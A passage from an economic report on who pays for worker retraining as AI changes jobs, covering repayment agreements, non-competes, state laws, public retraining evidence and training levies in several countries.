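The firm gained about $1,800 per driver from the 12-month contract, and the driver lost about $3,100. Hoffman and Burks avoid adding the two figures to estimate the contract's overall effect because the total depends heavily on the model's assumptions. They also note that drivers could be worse off if these contracts were banned and firms responded by training fewer people.

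That risk is hard to judge from this firm, which was already training drivers at a profit before it had any contract. The study shows that contracts made training more profitable, but not that they led to more of it. However, the economists called 30 large trucking firms and found that about half had offered license training at some point in the 2000s, typically with a contract.

Two other findings weaken the simple loan argument. The firm collected only about 30 percent of the penalties, even with the help of collection agencies. In a small survey of drivers who had left, 48 percent had taken jobs outside trucking or become unemployed, so the license was probably worth little to them. Only 12 percent had moved to another long-haul job.

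### Non-compete clauses and training

If employers train more when workers can't easily leave, non-competes should increase training too. US states differ widely in how readily courts enforce them, and *Consider This* (Starr 2019) uses those differences to study how enforcement relates to training and wages. Moving from no enforcement to average enforcement was associated with 14 percent more training, most of it paid for by firms, and with 4 percent lower hourly wages.

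The terms of enforcement also matter. In the 2015 working paper, Starr found more training and higher wages in states that enforce a non-compete only if the worker receives something extra for signing it, such as training, a raise or a promotion. In effect, this requirement provides compensation to workers who don't negotiate for it themselves.

Evidence from a ban points the same way on pay. When Hawaii outlawed non-competes for technology workers in 2015, mobility rose by 11 percent and new hires' wages by 4 percent, according to Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues in *Locked In?*

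Comparing individual workers instead of state laws gives a more favorable picture of non-competes. Gopal, Li and Rawling (2026), in *Do Non-Compete Agreements Help or Hurt Workers?*, followed Americans in their thirties and compared people who signed a non-compete in a new job with job changers who never signed one. Signers earned about 10 percent more at first and 5 percent more after six years. Lower-paid workers had slower wage growth after signing. The economists found no increase in formal training, but they think the higher pay reflects informal learning.

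The findings on pay can both be true, since an employer may pay workers extra for signing a non-compete while strict enforcement holds down wages across a state. The findings on formal training are harder to reconcile. Anyone who expects non-competes to lead employers to fund AI courses is relying mostly on Starr's result.

### What US law allows

In April 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission issued a rule that would have banned most non-competes and some repayment agreements. WilmerHale's *It's a TRAP!* reports that federal courts blocked the rule before it took effect, and that the commission, under a new administration, withdrew its appeals in September 2025. The general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board also rescinded a predecessor's memorandum on both kinds of clause, according to Mondaq's *Stay or Pay*. These changes leave regulation of the clauses to the states.

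California has one of the strictest laws. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 692* (2025) covers contracts that workers enter into from January 1, 2026. An employer may not require workers to sign a term that makes them pay a debt, fee or penalty if the job ends. The law makes five exceptions:

- government programs that repay or forgive loans;
- tuition for a degree from an accredited outside institution, if the degree is useful elsewhere and the worker's current job doesn't require it;
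- apprenticeships that the state has approved;
- bonuses at the start of a job, with repayment falling over at most two years;
- contracts for buying, financing or leasing a home.

Under the tuition exception, the employer must offer the agreement separately from the job contract, may not make the degree a condition of employment, and must name the amount in advance. That amount can't exceed what the employer paid and must fall in proportion to the time worked. Workers dismissed for reasons other than misconduct owe nothing. Workers can sue for their actual losses or $5,000 each, whichever is greater. *California's TRAP Reset*, by the law firm Littler (September 2026), describes amendments with new exceptions and a new timeline, so these details may change.

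New York's Trapped at Work Act bars employers from requiring employees to sign a promise to pay if they leave before a stated time. It takes effect on December 19, 2026, according to the New York State Senate's online text of the *Trapped At Work Act* (2025). Some employers may expect a later date, because Holland & Knight's *New York Amends Trapped At Work Act* (2026) gave February 13, 2027, while noting that the wording was ambiguous.

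The amendment in the New York State Senate's *S. 8822* (2026) lets employers reclaim tuition, fees and the cost of required materials for a "transferable credential". Its conditions are nearly the same as California's, but it defines the credential much more broadly. The definition includes licenses, certificates and proof of completing a course, if employers in the industry widely recognize them or they make the worker more employable elsewhere. It excludes training in the employer's own systems and policies, and safety training that the law requires. Employers may also reclaim bonuses and relocation payments, unless they dismissed the worker for a reason other than the worker's misconduct or misrepresented the job. The state can fine an employer $1,000 to $5,000 per worker, but workers can't sue under the act.

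Other states allow repayment within looser limits. WilmerHale reports that Colorado permits it for training different from normal on-the-job training, at reasonable cost and over at most two years. Wyoming lets an employer recover the full cost from anyone who leaves within two years and a smaller share after that.

New York's approach fits the distinction between general and specific skills. Repaying the cost of a general skill resembles paying off a loan for something the worker can still use after leaving, while a charge for a specific skill is an exit fee. A model law from the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts legislation for states to adopt, does the opposite. According to ProMarket, it would ban repayment for general training and allow it for specialized training. This is presumably meant to stop employers from charging for ordinary job skills.

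In case A, a New York employer could reclaim the $2,500 fee from the accountant if the certificate is widely recognized, but not the $1,500 in working time. A California employer could reclaim neither, because a short course isn't a degree. In case B, the insurer couldn't require the customer-service worker to repay it for teaching its own procedures in either state.

The translator in case C would need a new employer willing to pay for a credential. Both states bar employers from requiring repayment when the credential is a condition of the job, as it often is for someone entering an occupation. Contracts like the trucking firm's would probably be illegal in both. These rules protect beginners from debt but also remove a source of credit for the people who have the most trouble borrowing.

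### When the skill wears out before the contract does

A repayment agreement protects the employer if the worker leaves, but not if the skill loses its value. If the term is too long, it also shifts part of the risk of obsolescence to the worker. The table compares the balance still owed in the $12,000 example with the share of the $12,000 that the skill is still worth.

| Months worked | Balance owed | Left with a two-year half-life | Left with a one-year half-life | Left with a six-month half-life |
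|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $9,000 | $10,100 | $8,500 | $6,000 |
| 12 | $6,000 | $8,500 | $6,000 | $3,000 |
| 18 | $3,000 | $7,100 | $4,200 | $1,500 |
| 24 | $0 | $6,000 | $3,000 | $750 |

If the value of the training halves every two years, a worker who leaves always owes less than the training is still worth. If it halves every six months, a worker who leaves after a year owes twice what the training is still worth.

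A simple rule follows. A balance that falls evenly over $T$ years loses $1/T$ of its starting amount each year. A skill with a half-life of $h$ years loses value at a yearly rate of $0.693/h$ at first, and then more slowly. The balance never exceeds the remaining value if it falls at least as fast as the skill does at the start:

$$\frac{1}{T} \ge \frac{0.693}{h} \qquad\text{or}\qquad T \le 1.44\,h$$

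The longest fair term is therefore about 35 months if the skill's half-life is two years, 17 months if it is one year, and under 9 months if it is six months. A flat penalty, like the one in the trucking firm's first contract, breaks the rule at any half-life, because the skill loses value while the debt stays the same.

Neither California nor New York sets a maximum term for tuition agreements. A New York employer could spread the $12,000 over four years, and a worker whose skill had a one-year half-life would still owe $9,000 on leaving after a year, when $6,000 of the skill's value was left. Under Wyoming's rule, an employer could reclaim the full amount after 23 months, when the same skill had lost almost three-quarters of its value.

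A shorter term gives the employer less protection, but when skills become obsolete quickly, the employer also has less to lose from workers leaving. If the skills have a one-year half-life, a 17-month agreement would raise the most that the employer would spend on training from $5,300 to only about $6,100. Most of its potential loss comes from obsolescence, which an agreement to stay can't prevent.

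The mismatch is most likely when a skill loses value faster than anyone expected. Suppose the employer paid the $12,000 because it thought the skill had a ten-year half-life, and the half-life turns out to be one year. After 12 months, the employer can expect only about $2,650 more profit from the trained worker but would collect $6,000 if the worker quit. It would then gain by making the job unpleasant enough that the worker does so.

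A repayment contract may still discourage workers from quitting as the balance falls on schedule. Under the trucking firm's 18-month contract, drivers owed only about $1,100 by week 60, yet that was when the contract reduced quitting most. Hoffman and Burks suggest that drivers may have treated 18 months as a goal or not understood that the debt was shrinking. If so, the length of the contract affects whether workers stay, as well as the amount they owe.

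No repayment schedule works well when a skill can lose its value suddenly. If a better AI system replaces the tool after eight months, the worker in the example owes $8,000 for a skill that nobody wants. An agreement could cancel the balance once the employer stops using the tool. This would leave the risk with the employer, which chose the tool and can spread the loss more easily.

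## Public money for workers who lose their jobs

No employer has a reason to pay for retraining the translator in case C. The old agency has no work left for the translator, so it would get nothing back. Some firm in the new occupation will probably profit from the trained worker, but nobody knows yet which one. If a firm paid the $60,000 in advance, the translator might drop out or join a competitor, so the firm does better to wait and hire someone who already has the credential.

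### Why taxpayers might pay

Different arguments for public funding support different kinds of help. One is that the translator can't borrow $60,000 against a future salary. If that were the only obstacle, the state could lend the money, because a worker who gains $163,200 from retraining can afford to repay it. But the worker would still owe the debt if AI took over the new occupation too. *Job training needs new financing, not new debt* (The Hill, 2026) describes an alternative in which a government or charity pays for the course and recovers its money only if the training brings agreed results, such as higher earnings.

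Another argument for public money is that nobody sells insurance against the collapse of an occupation. Fire insurance works because few houses burn at once. If AI replaced translators, most insured translators would claim at once, and the people most worried about their jobs would be the first to buy a policy. An insurer would also struggle to tell whether someone couldn't find work or had stopped looking. The state can spread the loss across all taxpayers. This argument supports paying people whose occupation collapses whether or not they retrain, since they have lost income either way.

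The state also gets back some of what it spends on retraining, because trained workers pay more tax and may claim fewer benefits. Workers don't count those gains when deciding whether a course is worthwhile. This argument supports subsidies only for training that raises earnings.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) presents a model in which firms automate too much because they ignore part of the harm from displaced workers' lost wages. Retraining that helps those workers recover their income reduces this harm, so it benefits people other than the trainees.

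### When the state gets its money back

Suppose the translator's new occupation pays $15,000 a year more than the job available now, and the state collects 30 percent of any extra income. If the state pays the $15,000 in fees and other direct costs, its total cost is $28,500, because it also loses $13,500 in tax on the $45,000 that the translator doesn't earn while studying. Replacing the translator's lost take-home pay would add $31,500, for a total of $60,000.

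| Working years left | Half-life of the skill | Extra tax, in today's money | State's gain or loss if it pays the fees | State's gain or loss if it pays everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 years | $49,000 | +$20,500 | −$11,000 |
| 10 | 20 years | $30,400 | +$1,900 | −$29,600 |
| 30 | 3 years | $16,000 | −$12,500 | −$44,000 |
| 10 | 3 years | $15,100 | −$13,400 | −$44,900 |

For a worker with 30 working years left, the state breaks even on the fees if the skill has a half-life of about six and a half years. For a worker with ten years left, the half-life has to be about 14 years. For the state to break even on the whole cost, the half-life would have to be nearly 50 years, even for the worker with 30 years left.

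A program can be worthwhile even if the state doesn't recover its full cost in tax, because the translator's gain counts too. But free tuition can attract people to courses that cost more than they return. In the third row, the translator gives up $31,500 in take-home pay and later gains $37,400 after tax, so enrolling makes sense. But the state loses $12,500, so together they are $6,600 worse off.

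If retraining saved the state $3,000 a year in benefits for five years, those savings would be worth about $13,300 today and would cancel the state's loss in the third row. The state would do worse than the table shows if the translator took a job that another applicant would have filled, because the state would then gain less tax.

### A randomized test of training money

All of this depends on whether public retraining raises earnings. Most federal job training in the United States comes under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), which replaced a similar law in 2014. Jacobs writes in *AI & the Retraining Challenge* that about 200,000 people a year get training vouchers through WIOA's two main programs for adults, at a total cost of about $500 million, or $2,500 each. By comparison, the government spends $25 billion a year on Pell Grants for undergraduates.

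Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2018) reports on an experiment with the earlier version of these programs in 28 randomly chosen areas. Between 2011 and 2013, a lottery put job seekers into three groups. The first could use only basic services, such as a room with job listings. The second could also get individual help from counselors, and the third could get counseling and money for training.

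Over the next 30 months, the group with access to training money earned no more than the group with counseling alone. Only about 40 percent of people who trained for a specific occupation found a job in it. Access to counseling did raise earnings compared with basic services alone. Surveys show a gain of $7,100, or 20 percent, over 30 months, while government records show a smaller gain of $3,300 over three years.

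The result for training is weak evidence, though, because many people without access to the program's training money paid for courses another way. Half of those with access took a course, but so did 41 percent of those who had only counseling. Wilson (2019), writing for a group that campaigns for skills funding, argued in *Understanding the New Evaluation of WIA* that the study doesn't settle whether vocational training works. Mathematica also calls its own evidence on training inconclusive.

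### Moving toward AI or away from it

Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, found much better results in records from the same programs from 2012 to 2023. They matched each of about 108,000 trainees with a similar person who had received only job-search help. Both people in each pair had left jobs in the same broad occupation, with similar exposure to AI, and had finished the program in the same year.

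Trainees from highly exposed jobs, such as customer service and office work, earned about $1,470 more per quarter than matched workers, or roughly 14 percent. If that gain lasted and the state collected 30 percent of it, the extra tax would cover a $2,500 voucher in about a year and a half. Trainees who aimed for another highly exposed occupation gained about $1,040 per quarter, 29 percent less.

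The economists also estimated that 25 to 40 percent of occupations are "AI retrainable". An occupation qualifies if, on average, people who left it and trained moved to work that was both better paid and more exposed to AI than their matches' new work. Displaced legal workers, many of them paralegals, ranked highest. The estimate is a share of occupations, not of workers who can learn to use AI. Among trainees, 26 to 34 percent made such a move. People who leave the other occupations can still gain by moving to less exposed work.

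Exposure here means AI could do many of an occupation's tasks, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Much of the data comes from before generative AI, when the exposed tasks were mainly routine office work that ordinary software could do. The economists followed earnings for only three quarters after training and only for people who found work, although including the others barely changed the result. Caseworkers may also have chosen more promising people for training in ways the records don't show.

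### Ten years after trade adjustment

Evidence on longer-term effects comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for people who lost their jobs to imports or offshoring. The program paid for their training and extended their unemployment benefits while they studied. Government investigators decided which layoffs qualified, and some approved many more cases than others. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) followed about 300,000 people and compared similar workers whose cases went to lenient or strict investigators.

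Workers who got the assistance gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but were about $50,000 ahead after ten years. A third of the gain came from higher wages, and the rest from working more. Their yearly advantage peaked at about $9,300 three years after approval and had almost disappeared by the tenth year.

Hyman attributes the decline to skills becoming obsolete, partly because the pattern differed between states with long and short training programs.

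| Time since approval | Extra earnings, states with longer training | Extra earnings, states with shorter training |
|---|---|---|
| Training period, total | −$13,400 | −$5,000 |
| Year 3 | $7,600 | $12,400 |
| Year 6 | $9,600 | $7,000 |
| Year 9 | $5,800 | $4,300 |
| Whole period, total | $43,300 | $58,600 |

Short training raised earnings sooner, but the gain faded faster. From year 3 to year 9, the gain in states with shorter training halved about every four years. Workers in those states still earned more in total, because they gave up less income at the start. Workers in states with longer training were only $1,500 a year ahead by year 9, and would need another ten years at that rate to catch up. Many of the yearly estimates are imprecise. Part of the decline could also come from untrained workers gradually finding better jobs, which would shrink the gain even if the skills kept their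 value.

The state didn't recover its costs. Two years of full benefits cost $40,362 per worker, and a 30 percent tax on a $50,000 gain returns $15,000. Hyman calculates that each public dollar gave workers $1.14 in benefits. However, the formula counts extra tax revenue as a cost to the state and the cost of weaker job search as a saving. Correcting both errors reduces the figure to about $1.03, so workers gained roughly what taxpayers spent.

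Hyman's estimate of the yearly return to society depends on how much raising the tax harms the economy. The return is 9.1 percent if collecting a dollar costs the economy an extra 25 cents, and zero if it costs an extra 75 cents.

### Programs that train for one industry

Sector-based programs, which prepare people for jobs in a particular industry, get the best results. They screen applicants, teach job skills and workplace habits, and offer support during and after the course. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021) reviewed randomized trials of these programs for low-wage workers and found that the programs raised earnings by 12 to 34 percent. Most of the gain came from moving people into better-paid industries and occupations, which suggests that the skills mattered more than help with finding any job.

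Workers could also take the certificates to other employers. Katz and colleagues think employers provide too little of this kind of training because they fear other firms will hire away the workers they train, which is another reason to fund it publicly.

The gains are hard to repeat everywhere. The WorkAdvance trials enrolled 2,564 people with four training organizations. The research organization MDRC found that only some of the four raised earnings over the first three years, and only in some years. The programs also screened applicants, so the results apply to people they judged likely to succeed. Jacobs adds that a program may change who gets the good jobs without creating more of them.

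### Why the results differ

The experiment and the matching study may conflict less than they seem to. In the experiment, access to training money put only nine more people in every hundred through a course. If training adds $1,470 a quarter, the average difference between the groups would be about $130 a quarter, or 3 percent of what people were earning, which is easy to miss. The experiment therefore neither rules out nor confirms the gains that Hyman and colleagues found.

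The length of follow-up matters because people usually earn less while they study. An earlier matched study of Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Jacobs cites as a reason for doubt, found that participants were still earning slightly less than other displaced workers after four years. Hyman points out that many of those participants finished training just as a recession began, and that the study didn't follow them long enough to show a recovery.

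The job market also affects the results, but not consistently. Hyman and colleagues found that nearly all the gains came from the most recent years, when employers were short of workers. In the trade program, however, people from high-unemployment counties gained almost twice as much as others. They were also more likely to change industries and move elsewhere after training. Training may help most when good jobs are available locally or somewhere the worker is willing to go.

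None of these studies includes many people like the translator. In the experiment, 77 percent of participants had no education beyond high school, and a quarter hadn't worked in the previous five years. Earlier US studies generally found smaller gains for displaced workers than for low-income trainees, partly because displaced workers give up higher earnings to study.

### Training people for work that AI takes next

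A more serious objection is that public programs may teach skills that are about to lose their value. Jacobs reports in his Brookings article that retraining often moves people from one job at risk of automation to another, because organizers find it hard to predict demand.

Peterson (2025), in *Training for Obsolescence?*, explains how even a well-run school could put more time into skills that are about to lose their value. AI tutors work best for skills with clear rules and answers that a computer can check, and these are also the skills in which AI can most easily replace workers. A planner who sees only the better test results will spend more time on these skills just as the pay for them is about to fall. Peterson compares this planner with one who also expects the fall in pay, and shows that their choices differ more as AI spreads.

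A simplified version shows the size of the loss. Suppose a school divides 100 hours between a checkable skill, such as writing routine code, and a judgment skill, such as working out what a client needs. If it spends $h$ hours on the checkable skill, a graduate's value to employers is

$$V = 1.5\,w\sqrt{h} + \sqrt{100-h}$$

The square roots mean that each extra hour teaches less than the one before. The 1.5 means that an AI tutor makes teaching the checkable skill 50 percent more effective. $w$ is the pay for that skill relative to the other. A planner who assumes that pay won't change sets $w = 1$.

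| Pay for the checkable skill after graduation | Hours a planner gives it if pay isn't expected to change | Best number of hours | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 69 | 69 | 0% |
| Half as much | 69 | 36 | 6% |
| One-fifth as much | 69 | 8 | 23% |

Peterson's evidence that AI is best at teaching the skills it can replace is thin, and both of its measures are predictions. Twenty educators rated how much AI would help teach various skills, and a language model ranked how easily AI could replace those skills at work. When two skills were picked at random, the one AI was rated as helping more to teach was also ranked as more replaceable roughly 69 percent of the time.

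US retraining doesn't fit the model very well. The most common fields are health care and transportation, where AI affects teaching less than it does in programming. About 40 percent of trainees prepare for low-wage jobs, according to Jacobs. Nursing assistant, one of the most common, pays under $25,000 a year. AI may be slow to replace nursing assistants, but a translator who became one would earn $11,000 a year less than in the job available without retraining. So far, training people for low-paid work may be a more common mistake than teaching skills that AI makes obsolete.

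Some evidence still supports the objection. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) found that WIOA did little to help participants cope with automation, though very few people in the data received formal training. Most trainees in Hyman and colleagues' data moved to jobs at least as exposed as their old ones. Those who aimed for highly exposed work still gained, but nine months is too short to tell whether the gain lasts.

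Delay makes the problem worse. If it takes two years to approve, fill and teach a course, a skill with a three-year half-life loses 37 percent of its value before the translator can use it. The value of the retraining falls from $53,400 to $33,600. A skill with a 20-year half-life loses only 7 percent in the same time.

Trade Adjustment Assistance was slow partly because an investigator had to trace each layoff to trade. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) reports that the program failed to reach many of the people it was meant for. Tracing a layoff to AI would probably be harder. The Century Foundation has proposed extending the program to jobs lost to technology, with a government list of affected occupations to help decide who qualifies. A list would speed up decisions only if the government kept it up to date. Helping everyone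 who permanently loses a job would remove the need to establish why the job was lost.

### Broad education, short courses or cash

As skills become obsolete faster, the best choice among a long program, a short course and plain income support depends on how short the skills' half-life gets. Suppose the translator could take a three-month course instead of the fifteen-month program. The course costs $3,000 in fees and $9,000 in lost income, and adds $5,000 a year to pay, compared with $15,000 for the longer program. With 30 working years left, the total gain or loss, whoever pays, is as follows.

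| | 20-year half-life | 3-year half-life | 1-year half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen-month program | +$103,200 | −$6,600 | −$39,800 |
| Three-month course | +$42,400 | +$5,800 | −$5,300 |
| Income support without training | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Income support moves money from taxpayers to the translator, so it adds nothing to the total cost. It is the best choice when skills become obsolete so fast that no course repays its cost. In that case, it matters that the state doesn't require people to enroll to get help, because a translator who had to study for fifteen months to qualify would give up $45,000 in earnings for a skill worth about $20,000.

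Cash benefits also lead some people to look for work less urgently, and Hyman puts the cost of this at about 35 cents for each dollar of unemployment benefits. One way to reduce that cost is to pay only people who have found a job, covering part of the difference between their old wage and their new one. The translator has lost $12,000 a year, so covering half of that for two years would cost $12,000. The payments would replace some of the lost income but wouldn't make the translator more productive. In the trade program, Hyman found that the lasting gains came from training rather than from the benefits.

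Broad education holds its value longer than most training, since the German estimates imply that the pay advantage of a university degree takes about 25 years to halve. But a degree takes too long for most people in mid-career. Four years of study would cost the translator $144,000 in lost income alone. Even if the pay advantage took 20 years to halve and the translator worked for 30 years afterwards, the degree would have to add more than $13,000 a year to pay to cover that loss. A degree makes more sense before a first job, when a student gives up less income.

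Training through paid work may suit displaced workers better. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that in AI-exposed occupations, practical experience has become more valuable for people early in their careers, and workers who change occupations start again at that stage. Yet less than 10 percent of WIOA training takes place in a paid job, and only 2 percent is apprenticeship. Paid work also reduces the largest part of the translator's cost. If the translator produced $1,500 of useful work a month during the fifteen months, the cost of retraining would fall from $60,000 to $37,500, and retraining would be worthwhile even for a skill with a three-year half-life.

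## Levies, shared funds and charges on AI companies

Taxpayers fund most public retraining. Governments can also collect the money from employers or from the companies that build AI, or put it in accounts that workers control.

| Method | Who pays | Who probably bears the cost | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll levy | Employers | Mostly workers, through smaller raises | Employers gain from training that others paid for |
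| Personal training account | The state, sometimes employers | Taxpayers | Workers lack savings, or their employer won't train them |
| Wage subsidy during training | The state or a levy fund | Taxpayers or levy payers | Output falls while people learn |
| Fund run by unions and employers | Employers, under a collective agreement | Workers and employers | Workers need help around the time of a layoff |
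| Insurance | Workers, employers or the state | Whoever pays the premiums, or workers through wages | Pay falls after a job loss |
| Charge on AI developers | Developers | Their shareholders and customers | The cost of AI falls on people who didn't choose it |

### The British apprenticeship levy

Since April 2017, UK employers with a yearly pay bill above £3 million have paid a levy of 0.5 percent on the part above that amount. A company with a £10 million pay bill pays £35,000 a year. The money goes into an online account, which the company can use to pay for its apprentices' teaching and assessment but not their wages. The company loses any money it doesn't spend by the deadline. Long-serving managers can count as apprentices if they follow an approved program alongside their job.

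Total apprenticeship starts in England fell from about 500,000 a year before the levy to about 390,000 in 2018/19. Basic apprenticeships fell from up to 60 percent of starts to 37 percent, while higher-level ones rose from 4 to 19 percent. But Patrignani, Conlon and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of the Apprenticeship Levy on Apprenticeships and other training outcomes*, found that yearly starts at levy payers with pay bills of up to £8 million rose by about 0.5 per 100 employees relative to similar firms that were too small to pay. That is one extra apprentice a year for every 200 staff. An employer with 200 staff earning £30,000 each pays £15,000 a year in levy.

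Even that may overstate the effect. Smaller firms relied on government funding that was running short, which may explain some of the gap. The government also changed the rules on the length and content of apprenticeships at the same time.

In 2018/19 employers paid almost £2.4 billion into their apprenticeship levy accounts and spent £716 million from them. Part of this gap reflects delay, because employers had two years to spend each payment. But the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) had already predicted that most of the new revenue would not fund apprenticeships. Camden later reported in *OBR forecast hikes apprenticeship levy intake to £4bn next year* that the gap between levy receipts and training funds was still growing. Unspent money goes back to the Treasury to support smaller firms' apprenticeships, according to Loughborough University's *Apprenticeship funding explained*.

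The government now calls the scheme the Growth and Skills Levy and changed its rules in August 2026. New money in an employer's account expires after 12 months instead of 24, and the government no longer adds 10 percent to it. Once the account is empty, the employer must pay 25 percent of the cost for a new apprentice aged 25 or over, up from 5 percent. On a £3,000 course, that raises the employer's share from £150 to £750.

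Employers can also spend the money on short courses called apprenticeship units, which last 30 to 140 hours. Under the *Apprenticeship unit technical funding guide* (2026), providers get 30 percent of their fee once the learner has completed 30 percent of the hours, and the rest only if the learner finishes and passes.

The current AI units cover strategy, adoption and governance for leaders, so the accountant's 30-hour course in a single tool (case A) and most of the customer-service worker's training in the insurer's own procedures (case B) probably wouldn't qualify. The translator (case C) gets nothing, because the units are for people who already have a job. *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption* (Computer Weekly, 2026) reports that the government launched a separate £200 million fund in June to help businesses adopt AI and train their staff.

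### Who bears a levy

Employers decide what to offer a worker based on the total cost of employing them, including any levy. If most large employers pay the levy, workers can't easily avoid it by changing jobs, so employers can recover the cost through smaller raises. The IFS estimated that at least 60 percent of employees would work for a levy payer.

The UK's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, predicted that most of the levy would fall on wages and would lower average earnings by about 0.3 percent by 2020–21, or £90 a year on a £30,000 salary (OBR 2015). For a later rise in another payroll tax, the OBR assumed that businesses would pass on 60 percent of the cost in the first year and 76 percent in the next, according to The Independent.

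If the forecasters are right, the levy can move money from lower-paid workers to higher-paid ones, because better-educated employees get more training. In a large company, for example, cleaners would help pay for managers' courses.

Irish employers pay 1 percent of employees' earnings into a National Training Fund, which has an unspent surplus of about €1.8 billion, according to a recruiters' federation cited in *Recruiters welcome Budget investment for AI skills* (Kitson, 2026). In October the government assigned €150 million of the fund to AI training over three years, about 8 percent of that surplus. The federation argues that employers should help decide how the fund is used because they paid for it. But if the levy held down wages, workers have at least as strong a claim to a say.

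### Training that would have happened anyway

A subsidy achieves nothing when it pays for a course that the employer or worker would have bought without it. Economists call this *deadweight*. If a subsidy costs $S$ per trainee and only a share $a$ of trainees would otherwise have gone without training, each additional trainee costs

$$\frac{S}{a}$$

Suppose a fund pays the accountant's $2,500 fee, but four out of five accountants would have taken the course anyway. The fund then spends $12,500 for each additional course. If the course adds $2,400 in its first year and the skill has a two-year half-life, it is worth about $6,050 and costs $4,000, a gain of $2,050. The $10,000 spent on the other four accountants isn't lost, since they or their employers keep it. But if collecting each dollar of tax costs the economy 25 cents, raising the $12,500 costs $3,125, which exceeds the gain. The subsidy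 breaks even when about 30 percent of the courses it funds would not have been taken otherwise.

*Devolving skills* (2020), a study of an earlier British grant for employers who took on apprentices, cites reviews that found such incentives had modest effects and possibly substantial deadweight, meaning that they paid for training employers would have provided anyway. The levy has a similar problem, because a company with money in its account can train someone at no extra cost. The government has said that companies used some apprenticeships mainly to develop established employees aged 25 and over. According to its factsheet *Growth and Skills Levy* (2026), it withdrew funding from 16 programs in September, including those for team leaders, operations managers and chartered managers.

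Patrignani and colleagues found no sign that levy payers cut back on other training. However, their records cover only publicly funded courses, so they would not show a company replacing its own management course with a management apprenticeship. The shorter expiry period may make such replacements more common by encouraging companies to spend leftover money quickly.

Wage subsidies for retraining carry the same risk. The AI developer Anthropic (2026) proposes tax credits for companies that move workers into substantially different roles when they adopt AI, but warns that these could prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud. Some companies already move workers this way without a credit. Microsoft, for example, has been cross-training entry-level legal staff instead of cutting their jobs, according to Human Resources Director's *Tech giants back $500M push to retrain American workers*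 (2026).

### Why levies suit long-lived skills

The main economic argument for a levy is the poaching loss. A shared fund can make up for it, and the right subsidy is roughly what later employers gain. With the symbols used earlier, where $b$ is the worker's share of the yearly gain $G$, $r$ the discount rate, $\delta$ the depreciation rate and $s$ the separation rate, that gain is

$$\text{Later employers} = \frac{(1-b)\,G\,s}{(r+\delta)(r+\delta+s)}$$

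It shrinks quickly as the half-life gets shorter. The figures below are for the customer-service worker's $12,000 move, which brings a gain of $10,000 in the first year.

| Half-life | Employer's own gain | Subsidy needed for the employer to pay | Later employers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $15,700 | None | $26,200 |
| 2 years | $8,400 | $3,600 | $4,200 |
| 1 year | $5,300 | $6,700 | $1,400 |

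With a ten-year half-life, the insurer needs no help with a $12,000 move, but a shared fund could enable much more expensive training. A $40,000 program would need a subsidy of $24,300, which is less than later employers would gain from the training. With a half-life of two years, a levy can still help. With a half-life of one year, other employers would pay $6,700 for a benefit worth $1,400 to them. Most of the return that the insurer misses would go to the worker, so a loan or a temporary pay cut would work better.

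Levies can be as slow as other public programs. In England, a public agency has to approve each training unit and recommend its price before employers can use it. Levies also favor courses that come with an invoice, because a fund can't easily reimburse learning from a colleague, which is how many people learn AI tools. Levy money is probably better spent teaching managers how to choose and supervise AI systems, as the new British units do, than teaching any one product.

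### Singapore's personal accounts

Singapore also has a levy, of 0.25 percent on the first S$4,500 of monthly pay, which costs employers at most S$11.25 a month per worker. The country is better known for SkillsFuture, a national program that gives training money directly to workers. In 2016 every citizen aged 25 or over received S$500 for approved courses. In 2024 the government added S$4,000 for citizens aged 40 and over, for a narrower list of job-related courses. Workers keep the money when they change employers or lose a job, so the program can reach someone like the translator.

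Fees are only a quarter of the translator's $60,000 retraining cost. Singapore pays up to 90 percent of the fees on many courses for citizens aged 40 and over. Since 2025, those who take selected full-time courses can also claim half their previous average income, up to S$3,000 a month, for at most 24 months in a lifetime.

If the two currencies are treated as equal, a translator over 40 would get $2,000 a month for fifteen months, or $30,000. The fee subsidy could cover $13,500 of the $15,000 in direct costs, and the account could cover the rest. The translator would then bear about $15,000, a quarter of the total, and taxpayers would bear most of the remainder. A 38-year-old translator would get much less.

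The number of people who use their accounts doesn't show how much additional training the accounts create, because some users might have paid for the same courses themselves. Researchers could estimate this better by comparing people just above and just below the age limit of 40. Paying for courses without supervising them directly also makes fraud easier. In 2017 the authorities uncovered a criminal group that had used false claims to take about S$40 million in training subsidies.

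### Sweden's study support

Sweden helps people retrain before they lose their jobs. Since 2023, mid-career adults have been able to study full-time for up to 44 weeks while the state replaces 80 percent of their earnings, up to a ceiling. They can borrow more on top of this, and public education charges them no tuition. To qualify, they must have worked for at least eight of the previous fourteen years, including at least one of the last two.

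The grant came out of a bargain between employers and unions. Employers got more freedom to choose whom to dismiss when they cut jobs, and workers got paid time to study. Workers lost some job protection in the exchange, and that loss doesn't appear in the state's budget.

Under collective agreements, Swedish employers also pay a small share of payroll into transition funds that they run jointly with unions. TRR, the fund for white-collar workers in private companies, gives people who lose their jobs a personal adviser. The funds can top up the state grant for people whose earnings exceed its ceiling.

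If the state replaced 80 percent of the translator's lost income of $3,000 a month for ten of the fifteen months, it would cover $24,000 of the $45,000 total. The translator would have to pay for the last five months some other way. The rules suit a one-year course better than a complete change of occupation.

Applicants don't have to be at risk of losing their jobs, so some of the money will go to people who would have studied anyway. Early demand was much higher than expected, and many applicants waited a long time for a decision. The first students enrolled in 2023, so it is too early to tell whether any pay gains will last longer than those in the US trade program.

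The United States has few unions that could run such funds. Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes in *Solidarity Insurance for AI* that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining services, partly to bring more workers into contact with unions.

### Insurance against lower pay

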